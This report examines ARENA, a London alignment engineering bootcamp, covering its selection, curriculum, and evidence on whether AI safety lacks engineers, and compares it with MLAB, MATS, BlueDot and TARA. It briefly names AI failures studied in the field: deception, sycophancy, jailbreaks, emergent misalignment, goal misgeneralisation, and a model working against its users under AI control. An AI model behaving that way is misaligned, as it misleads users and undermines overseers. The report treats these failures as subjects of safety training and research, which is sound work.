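# ARENA's theory of change and the shortage of alignment research engineers

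## What does ARENA do, and how is it meant to produce research engineers?

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London that lasts four or five weeks. It uses set exercises to teach the machine-learning skills used in AI safety research to people who can already program.

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to find out when they don't. Typical failures are deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work on such failures as a slow loop in which someone proposes a method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix holds on new cases without damaging the model's general ability. A research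 engineer builds and runs the code, models and experiments for this loop. As one starter task for programmers new to the field, BlueDot Impact's *I'm an experienced SWE* suggests taking a published paper on jailbreak resistance and testing it on new prompts or on models of a different size. The engineer has to get someone else's messy code running, swap in the other model, and work out whether a changed result comes from the model or from a bug.

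Callum McDougall, who has since worked on interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, founded ARENA. In *Skilling-up in ML Engineering for Alignment* (April 2022), he asked engineers and employers how a community group in Cambridge could increase the supply of alignment engineers. The first cohort followed around late 2022 and had five full-time participants, according to a comment under *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's September 2023 report on the second cohort. The second cohort spent six weeks in a WeWork office shared with SERI MATS (now MATS), a research fellowship in which participants spend weeks or months on a research project, usually under a mentor. Since January 2024, ARENA has run at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that AI safety organisations share. Its main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which began supporting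 it in February 2023.

### The chain of steps

A theory of change is the series of steps through which a programme's activities are expected to produce its intended result. ARENA's has four steps. The staff look for able people who are likely to work on AI safety, teach them machine learning, place them among people already in the field, and help them move into jobs faster. They judge each cohort by these four steps.

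The founding argument for ARENA was about what holds individual newcomers back. O'Rourke and McDougall called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety". They wrote that universities lagged far behind the cutting edge and that studying alone was hard. Some participants had never encountered the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in their undergraduate courses. This explains why a person might fail to enter the field, but not whether the field lacks engineers. A course could remove these obstacles for its participants even if there weren't enough jobs for them afterwards.

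O'Rourke and McDougall wanted the second cohort to build skills, take steps in their careers, and form their own views of the rival approaches to alignment. ARENA's listed goals no longer include the last of these, but now include finding good participants and integrating them into the community.

ARENA's mission has also changed. In 2023 it wanted to prepare people "for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety". A year later it offered "skills, tools, and environment" for contributing to alignment in technical roles. By September 2025 it was offering "ML engineering skills, community, and confidence", and it kept that wording in 2026. The mission no longer mentions research engineers, though the programme's name still does. The newer aim is easier to meet, since a participant can gain skills, contacts and confidence without getting a job. It also fits what alumni do next, as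 ARENA's call for its ninth cohort lists the fellowships they went on to (MATS, LASR Labs, Pivotal) before any employer.

### Selection

Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and then have an online interview. ARENA describes the test as "Leetcode-style", meaning short programming puzzles like those software companies set job candidates. For the eighth cohort, the form opened on 24 February 2026 and decisions went out on 15 April, about six weeks before the start. ARENA had learned to allow this much time after its fourth cohort, when it completed selection within a month and concluded that it had probably lost strong candidates who could not arrange five weeks' leave at such short notice.

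The staff select for technical aptitude, especially in Python, and for how likely a person is to go into safety work rather than general AI development. The second criterion matters because both kinds of work require the same skills. When the report on the second cohort came out, a reader commented that ARENA seemed to have trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers", people who make AI more powerful. McDougall replied that the staff had selected strongly for familiarity with alignment and had advertised where such people would see it. They still advertise narrowly. But applicants who intend to work on safety may not end up doing so. In the same discussion, a participant from that cohort who preferred alignment work but could not get steady funding for it reported "a good chance" of working on capabilities the following year.

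Admission to ARENA has become more competitive, though not steadily. ARENA had about 350 applications for the fourth cohort, 330 for the fifth, 280 for the sixth, 370 for the seventh and 571 for the eighth. It reports 30 offers for the eighth cohort in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits its attendance numbers, since eight of the 35 could not come and 27 people started. Of those, 26 finished. With 35 offers, ARENA accepted roughly one in sixteen applicants, compared with one in eleven for the fourth cohort.

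Participants' backgrounds have also shifted away from professional software engineering. In the fourth cohort, ten of the 33 participants had more than four years' experience as software engineers. In the eighth, only four of 26 had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year, while twelve held or were pursuing doctorates and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships.

Hard selection also makes the later links in ARENA's theory of change difficult to judge. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and people this able might have entered the field anyway. Admission alone may also help them through signalling, because an employer can treat a place on ARENA as proof of ability, whatever the participant learned there.

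### Teaching

Much of the early curriculum came from a deep-learning course by Jacob Hilton and from MLAB, an earlier bootcamp by Redwood Research. ARENA now gives each subject a week. An optional opening week teaches how to build neural networks in PyTorch, the standard software library, and how training adjusts their internal numbers, or weights, to reduce error. All but two of the eighth cohort took it.

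The next week is on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The third subject is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Participants begin with simple game-like environments and work up to RLHF, which trains language models on human judgements of their answers. The fourth subject is evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Participants write a multiple-choice benchmark, run it on current models with software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and build an agent, a language model that can use tools and act over several steps. ARENA added this week in 2024, when its staff knew of no good teaching material on safety evaluations.

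ARENA no longer has a chapter on training at scale, which covered splitting the training of a large model across many processors. Participants spent four days on it in 2023 and rated it low for structure. In *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) announced that they would drop the chapter and keep only some parts. This was an odd choice for a course meant to train engineers, because the chapter was the most purely engineering part of the syllabus.

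The material added since is closer to research. After the seventh cohort, the staff finished what ARENA calls its biggest expansion yet. McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each taking a day or two. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Another covers interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer. Other additions cover new ways to read a model's internal states, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify, and AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users.

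A normal day starts with a lecture. Participants then pair up and work through a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code they can run. They fill in missing functions, run automatic tests on them and, when stuck, call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack. Before leaving, they complete a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with partners they work well with. Most participants don't finish all the material in the notebooks, and some of the eighth cohort got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

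Building a small transformer is the exercise on which the whole interpretability chapter rests, and McDougall and O'Rourke warned that participants could attempt nothing else in it first. The model is GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each and represents every token (a word or part of a word) by 768 numbers. The participant writes it one component at a time. In an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, the code computes three short lists of numbers for each position *i*: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, each 64 numbers long. The score that position *i* gives to position *j* is

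*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √64.

The participant then has to mask the scores for all later positions, so that the model cannot use the word it is supposed to predict. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to one, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values.

One automatic test runs the new component on random numbers and checks the shape of the output. Another loads GPT-2's trained weights into the participant's code, gives it the same input as a working copy of GPT-2, and compares the two outputs number by number. The second test matters more because code with a forgotten mask runs without an error message. The model can then see the tokens it is supposed to predict, so it looks better in training than it is. Much of a research engineer's job is catching mistakes like this and turning designs on paper into working code. The exercise also teaches participants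 where to find each quantity inside the model, which they need to know in the following days, when they alter those quantities to see what changes.

The later exercises come from real research. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall (2024) describes first replicating a paper, often over one intense weekend, and then dividing the finished code into functions for students to write, each of which should test a single idea. Students get hints wherever McDougall got stuck. Each section should end in a result, such as a plot or language model output, and not just a passed test. Participants therefore work through the steps of replicating a paper with guidance from someone who has already done it.

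Participants get less of that help in the capstone, a small research project that fills the last week. One project in the second cohort studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. In training the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and the network had partly learned to head for the corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system learns a goal that matched its reward in training but doesn't match it in other situations. Other researchers had already studied the network, and the project aimed to find where inside it the mistaken goal arose. This was a research sprint, about a week's work on a question with no known answer. Several participants in that cohort kept working on their capstones long after the course ended.

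Some capstones are less open-ended. The third cohort replicated existing papers, and ARENA promised the ninth cohort a one-week research project but still strongly encouraged replication. Because a replication has a known target, it is better practice for engineering than for choosing a research question.

### The office and the careers week

Working at LISA is meant to help participants learn things they cannot learn from the notebooks. The office's tenants include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety; and several fellowships and independent researchers. The staff expect participants to learn over lunch what the work is like, which questions people think are important and who is hiring. One participant in the fourth cohort met a team from LASR Labs that was working on nearly the same problem and "was able to connect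 with them and learn a couple of things". The office has also become crowded, and four people in the eighth cohort found that the crowding affected their concentration.

The last week is also a careers week, which ARENA introduced with the fifth cohort because participants in the fourth had found the end of the programme abrupt. Between sessions on their capstones, participants now hear talks on the job market and can speak one-to-one with alumni who work in AI safety. In the eighth cohort, the careers speakers came from MATS and Apollo Research, where participants might well apply next.

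ARENA scheduled its ninth cohort for 5 October to 6 November 2026 and expected about 30 participants. No report on it seems to have appeared by early December, but Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, links to a call for applicants to a tenth cohort. After the eighth cohort, ARENA wrote that it wanted to "scale up in the near future", but gave no size, date or budget. The teaching material is spreading faster than the bootcamp. Zhang worked through it alone. AI Safety Montréal began a free course, *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, in November 2026, in which up to twelve people at a time study ARENA's notebooks with an instructor over 14 Saturdays.

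## Is alignment research short of engineers?

The word "bottleneck" covers two claims about engineers in alignment research. One is that there is a shortage, with safety teams having work for engineers and money to pay them but unable to find enough good ones. The other is that there is a barrier to entry, because nobody will hire newcomers who have never built or run machine-learning systems.

A lack of engineering experience can keep people out of alignment research even when the field has enough engineers. Suppose that safety teams have ten posts for research engineers and forty applicants good enough to fill them. An applicant with no engineering experience will lose to all forty and correctly conclude that inexperience is the obstacle. A bootcamp may bring this person up to the standard of the others, but the field will still have ten engineers at the end of the year. If the newcomer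 gets a job, the field gains only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have been hired. If there were only six good applicants for the ten posts, the same bootcamp would fill an empty post, and the field would gain all of the new engineer's work.

ARENA's effect on the field therefore depends on which of these markets exists. We can't tell from the difficulties newcomers face, because they look much the same in both.

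### The appeal of 2021

The claim that alignment research is short of engineers draws heavily on Andy Jones's post *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). Jones worked at Anthropic and wrote that its safety work was "limited by a shortage of great engineers". Several other safety organisations had told Jones that they were short of engineers too. Five months later, McDougall linked to the post when asking how a group in Cambridge could train more engineers.

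Jones's argument starts from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, people in AI safety could only predict what might go wrong with advanced systems. GPT-3 was no great threat itself, but it might already have some of the problems of later systems, and solutions that worked on it might carry over to them, so experiments became worthwhile. Experiments on a real model need hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people in the field had learned to handle projects of that size. Jones also thought that the old division of labour, in which researchers wrote a rough prototype and engineers cleaned it up, was disappearing because the prototypes themselves now needed serious engineering.

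Jones set a high standard, asking whether the reader could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. Jones reasoned that anyone who could change PyTorch could probably change Anthropic's internal code, which was what its staff did all day. Experience with distributed systems and the ability to read research papers helped but were not required. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining.

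A bootcamp like ARENA could only partly relieve that shortage. Jones wanted people who were already excellent at software, whereas ARENA teaches machine learning to people who can program. Few of its eighth cohort had worked for long as software engineers. Jones had meant to publish a companion post on how to reach the standard, but found it "a much more difficult topic than I expected".

Many of the replies came from people who were struggling to enter the field. One engineer with more than five years' experience said the guide Jones recommended seemed to be for people with no experience, and asked how an average engineer becomes a great one. A self-taught web programmer described four frustrating years of trying to get into a field where people kept declaring an emergency but there seemed to be room only for top programmers in the Bay Area. About 500 people had applied to Redwood Research's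 bootcamp, and commenters set up a chat server for those who wanted to study its curriculum on their own.

An employer couldn't find engineers, and would-be engineers couldn't find a way in. Both can be true if most applicants fall well short of the standard, in which case good training would also do the most for the field. But Jones was recruiting for a growing company and gave no figures for unfilled jobs, so the post is good evidence of what one employer wanted in 2021 but tells us little about the field as a whole.

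Two years later, in ARENA's own statement, O'Rourke and McDougall described a "massive bottleneck" between newcomers and a first job, which is not evidence that safety teams were short of engineers.

When O'Rourke and McDougall were deciding whether to run ARENA again, they asked whether there were enough full-time jobs for the people they trained, and conceded that roles at the top safety labs were "rare and highly competitive". They still judged that demand was sufficient. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had asked ARENA about promising participants, OpenAI had hired one, and another had reached the final rounds for a research engineering post at Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence of a shortage, since recruiters look for outstanding people even when applicants are plentiful. O'Rourke and McDougall also hoped that some participants would become independent researchers or found organisations,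 which would add jobs to the field.

### What employers have said since

MATS has twice asked employers what they need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Carson Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for half an hour to two hours each. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors come up with new research directions and link theory to experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers understand the research but contribute mostly by managing people and projects.

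| Where | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

Engineers appear under that name only once, in second place at the smallest organisations. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team thought this understated their importance. The commenter wrote that the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems, but added that the team's most important vacancy was for managers. One of the interviewers replied that a research engineer is largely a kind of Iterator, and that many interviewees had said things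 like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them".

On that reading, employers in 2024 did want roughly the alignment research engineers ARENA is named for, but with more skill than a five-week course can teach. The leading companies required very strong software skills because an enormous codebase may overwhelm a new developer. yams and colleagues also estimated that an Iterator hired from outside the field could need six months or more of further training.

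These findings are hard to check because the interviewees were anonymous, and yams and colleagues published a summary of the consensus without saying how many interviewees held each view. They also asked mainly about the needs of existing organisations. One reader compared asking those organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

By the end of 2025 the main complaint had become that there were many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, according to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders interviewed by John Teichman of MATS. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so a team may have the money for another hire but nobody with time to supervise them. Such teams choose people who need almost no supervision, and they rely most on recommendations from people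 who have worked with the candidate.

When supervisors are scarce, a bootcamp that trains more competent beginners adds to the number of people waiting for supervision. People who can work alone take up little of a senior researcher's time. The interviewees still thought bootcamp-style training in machine learning was important, but they also wanted people who could navigate large production codebases and who had research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Five weeks with a teaching assistant on call is a short time to learn these skills.

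The leading AI companies still need engineers to build safety measures into their products. These engineers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and people can't learn to do this outside such a company. According to MATS, the companies mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. So a recent ARENA graduate is seldom the obvious candidate for the jobs that still need great engineers of the kind Jones described.

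Teichman did all the interviews and analysis, and called the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations. Because MATS trains junior researchers, it has little to gain from reporting that they are plentiful, which makes that finding easier to believe.

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reaches much the same view from about three years of posts and documents on hiring, collected in late April 2026. Fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Senior researchers who could mentor these people are scarce, and research managers are even scarcer, although a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

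This is not fully independent evidence, because much of what people in the field believe about its labour market comes from one organisation, MATS. Zurek had been in the field for four months and warned that most of the review drew on material from MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* also names research managers, executives and mid-career staff as hard to find. It says other leaders agree, but its main source is a conversation with Kidd. Kidd also told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of building up the field, and he based this on the 31 interviews of 2024.

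Zurek did find a shortage of one technical skill, information security. Nearly half of the jobs at AI labs on the 80,000 Hours job board required it, but very few programmes train people in it, and ARENA has no week on it.

The scarcest people may now be generalists, who run programmes, manage operations, recruit staff or give out grants. Zurek reports, on anecdotal evidence, that vacancies for these roles attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. Most training programmes select for research skill, so a capable organiser has few ways to gain experience or become known. An organisation may be unable to grow without a good head of operations, and hiring one could let it take on several researchers. If this is right, the number of research jobs depends partly on the supply of generalists, and training more engineers won't create more of those jobs.

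Employers may be making this shortage worse. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews, describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one post, and a hiring manager who routinely saw at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to go further. Yet it also reports that some posts stayed empty for months, and that one candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Eighteen of the 25 interviewees were professionals trying to get into the field, so the sample leans towards people with a grievance. Some employers also complained that candidates with impressive CVs did badly when given real work.

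### What coding agents do to the demand

Coding agents now do a good part of the engineering work that Jones was recruiting people for in 2021. The share of new code at Google written by AI was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later, and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

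The argument that engineering skill is losing value is that a team needs fewer people for the well-defined part of its work if an agent can do it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested this on a small scale with a typical research engineering task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups had AI help, so the saving comes only from replacing one model with a better one. The study is a pilot on a single task, but it directly measured the human time that research engineering work takes.

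The effect may already be visible in the pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR's estimate is highly uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

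The opposing argument is that engineers will still be needed, but for design, checking and infrastructure. Evidence from Google supports this. Human developers there still review AI-written code, according to The Decoder. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. That finding may already be going out of date. In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

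Benoit Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, says that generating code has become comparatively easy, but people are still needed for software architecture, planning and understanding a large codebase, which remain difficult. OpenAI's measurements of its own agents, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, fit this fairly well. The agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and do well at checking training runs, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model. They are therefore weakest at something close to the heavy custom software that Jones said safety research depended on.

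The two arguments apply to engineers at different career stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. The employers MATS interviewed found senior engineers far better at using agents than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices badly designed code from an agent and sends it back, while a beginner often accepts it and builds on it until someone has to rewrite all of it. These employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

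Coding agents could still raise the demand for engineers for a while by making code faster to write. In 2024 the safety teams at the leading companies had a large backlog of experiments, and a team that can run ten times as many experiments needs people to check ten times as many results. But checking results is senior work, and the field is already short of senior people. Agents therefore probably make it harder for newcomers to enter the field, whatever their effect on the total number of jobs. It is also unclear how useful ARENA's coding exercises still are.

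Agents are also getting better at checking, so engineers can't count on that work lasting. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also work on alignment. By then, someone who finished ARENA's ninth cohort in November 2026 would have had sixteen months in the field.

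## How does ARENA differ from MLAB, MATS and AI Safety Fundamentals?

ARENA addresses a lack of machine-learning engineering skill, one obstacle that keeps people out of alignment research. MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp that Redwood Research ran in 2022, addressed the same obstacle and supplied much of ARENA's method. AI Safety Fundamentals and MATS serve people with different gaps. AI Safety Fundamentals, a reading and discussion course from BlueDot Impact, is for people who have heard that AI may be dangerous but don't know what researchers are doing about it. MATS is a better fit for people who can already build models but have never chosen a research question or had a supervisor.

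| | AI Safety Fundamentals (now BlueDot's Technical AI Safety) | MLAB (2022) | ARENA | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | Three weeks and an optional fourth | Four or five weeks | 10 to 12 weeks; some fellows stay six months or more |
| Format | Reading, then online discussion in groups of about eight | Lectures and pair programming in Berkeley | Lectures and pair programming in London | Research project under a mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London |
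| Entry level | A basic idea of how language models learn | Strong programmer with a year of university maths | Able Python programmer with an interest in safety | Strong reasoning and research potential |
| Pay | None, but the course is free | Travel, housing and food | Travel, housing and food | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and computing |
| Product | An overview of the field | Finished exercises | Finished exercises and a one-week capstone | A piece of research, often a paper |
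| Current size | Over 10,000 people since 2022, across all BlueDot courses | No longer runs; 28 people in the first round | About 30 a cohort | 120 fellows in summer 2026; now three cohorts a year |

### Knowing what the problem is

In 2022 the organisers of AI Safety Fundamentals still worked at EA Cambridge, a community group. Participants read set texts and then discussed them in small groups with a facilitator. The discussion plans consisted of a few open questions, and the organisers often didn't know who had turned up.

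The format has since become tighter. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has six units, each with two to three hours of reading and writing followed by a two-hour video call led by someone who works in the field. Like ARENA, it covers interpretability, evaluations and AI control, but a participant can finish it able to explain RLHF without ever having run it. BlueDot lists ARENA and MATS among the places its alumni go next. Some bootcamps expect this kind of preparation. *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* asks for basic familiarity with AI safety and gives AI Safety Fundamentals as an example.

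BlueDot has tried to work out what the 2022 course achieved. The organisers had offered places to 342 people. BlueDot judged from CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms that 18 were already working on AI safety at the time. In early 2024 it searched all 342 people's online profiles and publications for signs of safety work, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

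That is an increase of 105 people, but BlueDot credits the course with only about 20 of them. On their 2022 application forms, 85 of the 105 had written that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least a tentative plan for doing so. The other 20 had intended to do something else or had no career plan. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 had done since and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. It claims only that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

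This method assumes that what people wrote on a form predicts what they would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some people with no interest in AI safety that January would probably have developed one anyway. Some of the 85 might also have dropped their tentative plans without the course, so the figure of 20 could be too high or too low. The course still compares well with MATS on cost. At £440 per student, 342 students cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If the true number were five, the cost would be about £30,000 each. A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received $27,000 in stipend and computing, not counting housing and meals.

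BlueDot's more recent claims are harder to assess. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes, found that BlueDot said 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates.

### Learning to build models

A coding bootcamp inspired MLAB. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt look back on why Redwood, a non-profit that does alignment research, started MLAB. Shlegeris had come to America at 19 to attend App Academy, a web development bootcamp, and had loved it. Many of the other students had failed at a first career and were desperate to learn. Because people were around to help whenever someone got stuck, students could program for most of the day. Shlegeris wanted the same for machine learning.

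Redwood ran the first MLAB in January 2022 and planned a second for that August, with about 40 places. Redwood's call for the second round described about eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week. Participants wrote an image-recognition network from scratch and loaded a trained model's weights into it. They also wrote a simple copy of part of PyTorch, including the code that calculates how to adjust each weight. In the second week they built two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and in the third they split models across several processors and did some reinforcement learning.

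ARENA participants would recognise nearly all of this. The training-at-scale chapter that ARENA dropped after 2023 covered much the same material as MLAB's third week.

ARENA has moved furthest from MLAB in how much alignment it teaches. MLAB's main curriculum had almost none, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris thought that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later. ARENA's newer chapters on alignment science and evaluations reflect a different view. Shlegeris also preferred small exercises to replicating whole papers, because students find out sooner whether they got something right. ARENA also mostly uses small exercises, except in the capstone.

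The two bootcamps also had different owners, which probably matters more than the syllabus. Redwood wanted MLAB's participants to do good safety research at Redwood, to do it elsewhere, or to do other useful work with a better knowledge of machine learning, and Shlegeris recalls caring about these roughly equally. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't take a job immediately, so Redwood made offers to four of the perhaps nine or ten who could. ARENA has no research team of its own, so its graduates have to convince other employers to hire them.

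Shlegeris attributes about 70% of the motivation for MLAB to helping people who were already interested in safety get jobs and do them better, and the rest to attracting people who weren't. One participant from a trading firm said they were very unlikely to move into safety because of the salary, but now works on safety at an AI company. Perhaps the majority of MLAB's participants went on to work in the field, though Shlegeris says that for many of them "we were not counterfactual".

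Redwood never seems to have explained why MLAB stopped. Participants in the second round gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, so dissatisfaction wasn't the reason. In October 2022 Redwood announced REMIX, in which 30 to 50 people would spend a month or more on interpretability research in Berkeley, with only the first week taught like MLAB. When a reader of the announcement asked whether REMIX was replacing MLAB, Redwood answered that it had "no concrete plans one way or the other". By December Shlegeris was having doubts about interpretability itself, and in 2023 Redwood turned to other research. MLAB may have ended simply because a bootcamp attached to a research group is easy to drop when the group changes direction.

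Outside critics of Redwood thought MLAB had worked fairly well for recruiting. They were much more critical of REMIX, where they had heard that many projects failed, predictably and avoidably, because the junior participants had too little research mentorship.

### Doing research under a mentor

MATS organises its programme around mentors. Each mentor, alone or with colleagues, leads a "stream" with its own research agenda, and applicants apply to particular streams. Mentors interview candidates, often set them a work test, and rank them. MATS then matches mentors and candidates using rankings from both. Each fellow works on a project within the stream and has a research manager as well as a mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the summer cohort had 100 mentors and 120 fellows, some of whom could expect an extension of at least six months.

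In a reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd called mentors MATS's main client. They volunteer their time, and the best ones will work only with the strongest applicants. ARENA needs far less from senior researchers, because a few teaching assistants can help a whole room with exercises whose answers they know.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or one in 18, which makes MATS roughly as selective as ARENA's eighth cohort. MATS has published the formula it used to score applicants for its empirical track:

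score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering, which is what ARENA mainly teaches, made up half of the technical execution mark and 17.5% of the total score. Software engineering made up another 30% of the technical execution mark, and mathematics 20%. Research skills counted for almost three times as much as machine-learning engineering, and MATS cut the research score by up to 40% if an applicant's experience was far from the work of their chosen streams. An ARENA graduate whose only research was a one-week capstone could do well on engineering and still miss the top 600 or so whose applications went on to mentors.

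MATS also reports what happens to its alumni more clearly than most programmes do, though not completely. It says that 75% of those who took part before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", but not how many people it counted. Its latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents and no stated response rate. MATS had taken 446 fellows by the time it advertised the summer 2026 programme, so perhaps three in ten answered. One table in the results shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, which contradicts the range of 50% to 80% or more in the accompanying text. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

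The survey is more useful for showing what alumni think they gained from the programme. Better research or technical skills had the most mentions, at 32, but a stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. So a good part of what MATS provides is signalling and contacts, which a bootcamp can offer only in a weaker form. For example, a teaching assistant who has watched someone do exercises for a month can't write as strong a reference as a research supervisor can.

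In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS heard from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. More than a third of the respondents doing alignment work were researching independently rather than working or interning at an organisation.

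### Moving between programmes

Some people move from BlueDot to ARENA to MATS, but not everyone follows that order. One respondent to the 2024 survey did MATS first and would rather have done it a year later, having since gained "more ML skills through ARENA". Another, who had left a job as a machine-learning engineer, thought that staying there might have improved their engineering more than MATS did.

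ARENA is not a required step on the way to MATS, and most fellows seem to take other routes. Chris Clay collected the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, which Thomas-Walters describes as the largest alumni dataset in the field. Only 80 of them (12%) had done another fellowship first, and 72 (11%) did one afterwards. At MATS, 33 of 218 had done one before and 15 did one later, so MATS tends to come after other fellowships rather than before them. Clay found only seven people who had gone directly between ARENA and MATS, compared with 13 for SPAR, a part-time research programme. However, ARENA was not among the nine fellowships, so its alumni appear only if they also did one of them, and some people may leave a five-week course off their profile.

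Many people can't attend ARENA because they can't leave a job or family for five weeks. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, teaches them ARENA's material on Saturdays over 14 weeks. TARA ran its first cohort in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with one remote teaching assistant. It chose 21 people from 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150, and those who finished got A$165 back.

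A TARA week covers about one ARENA day, so the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers left out reinforcement learning and kept three weeks for a project. On average, participants gave themselves a 42% chance of finishing ARENA's material alone. The programme cost only A$18,880, or about A$900 a person, partly because volunteers ran it and the venues were free. For its second round of 2026, TARA advertised in twelve cities, from Auckland to Delhi, and planned to run wherever it found enough strong applicants.

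TARA later traced 15 of its 19 graduates from 2025 and found that nine had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. It reports this as 60%, but the figure for all 19 could be between 47% and 68%, depending on the four it didn't trace.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

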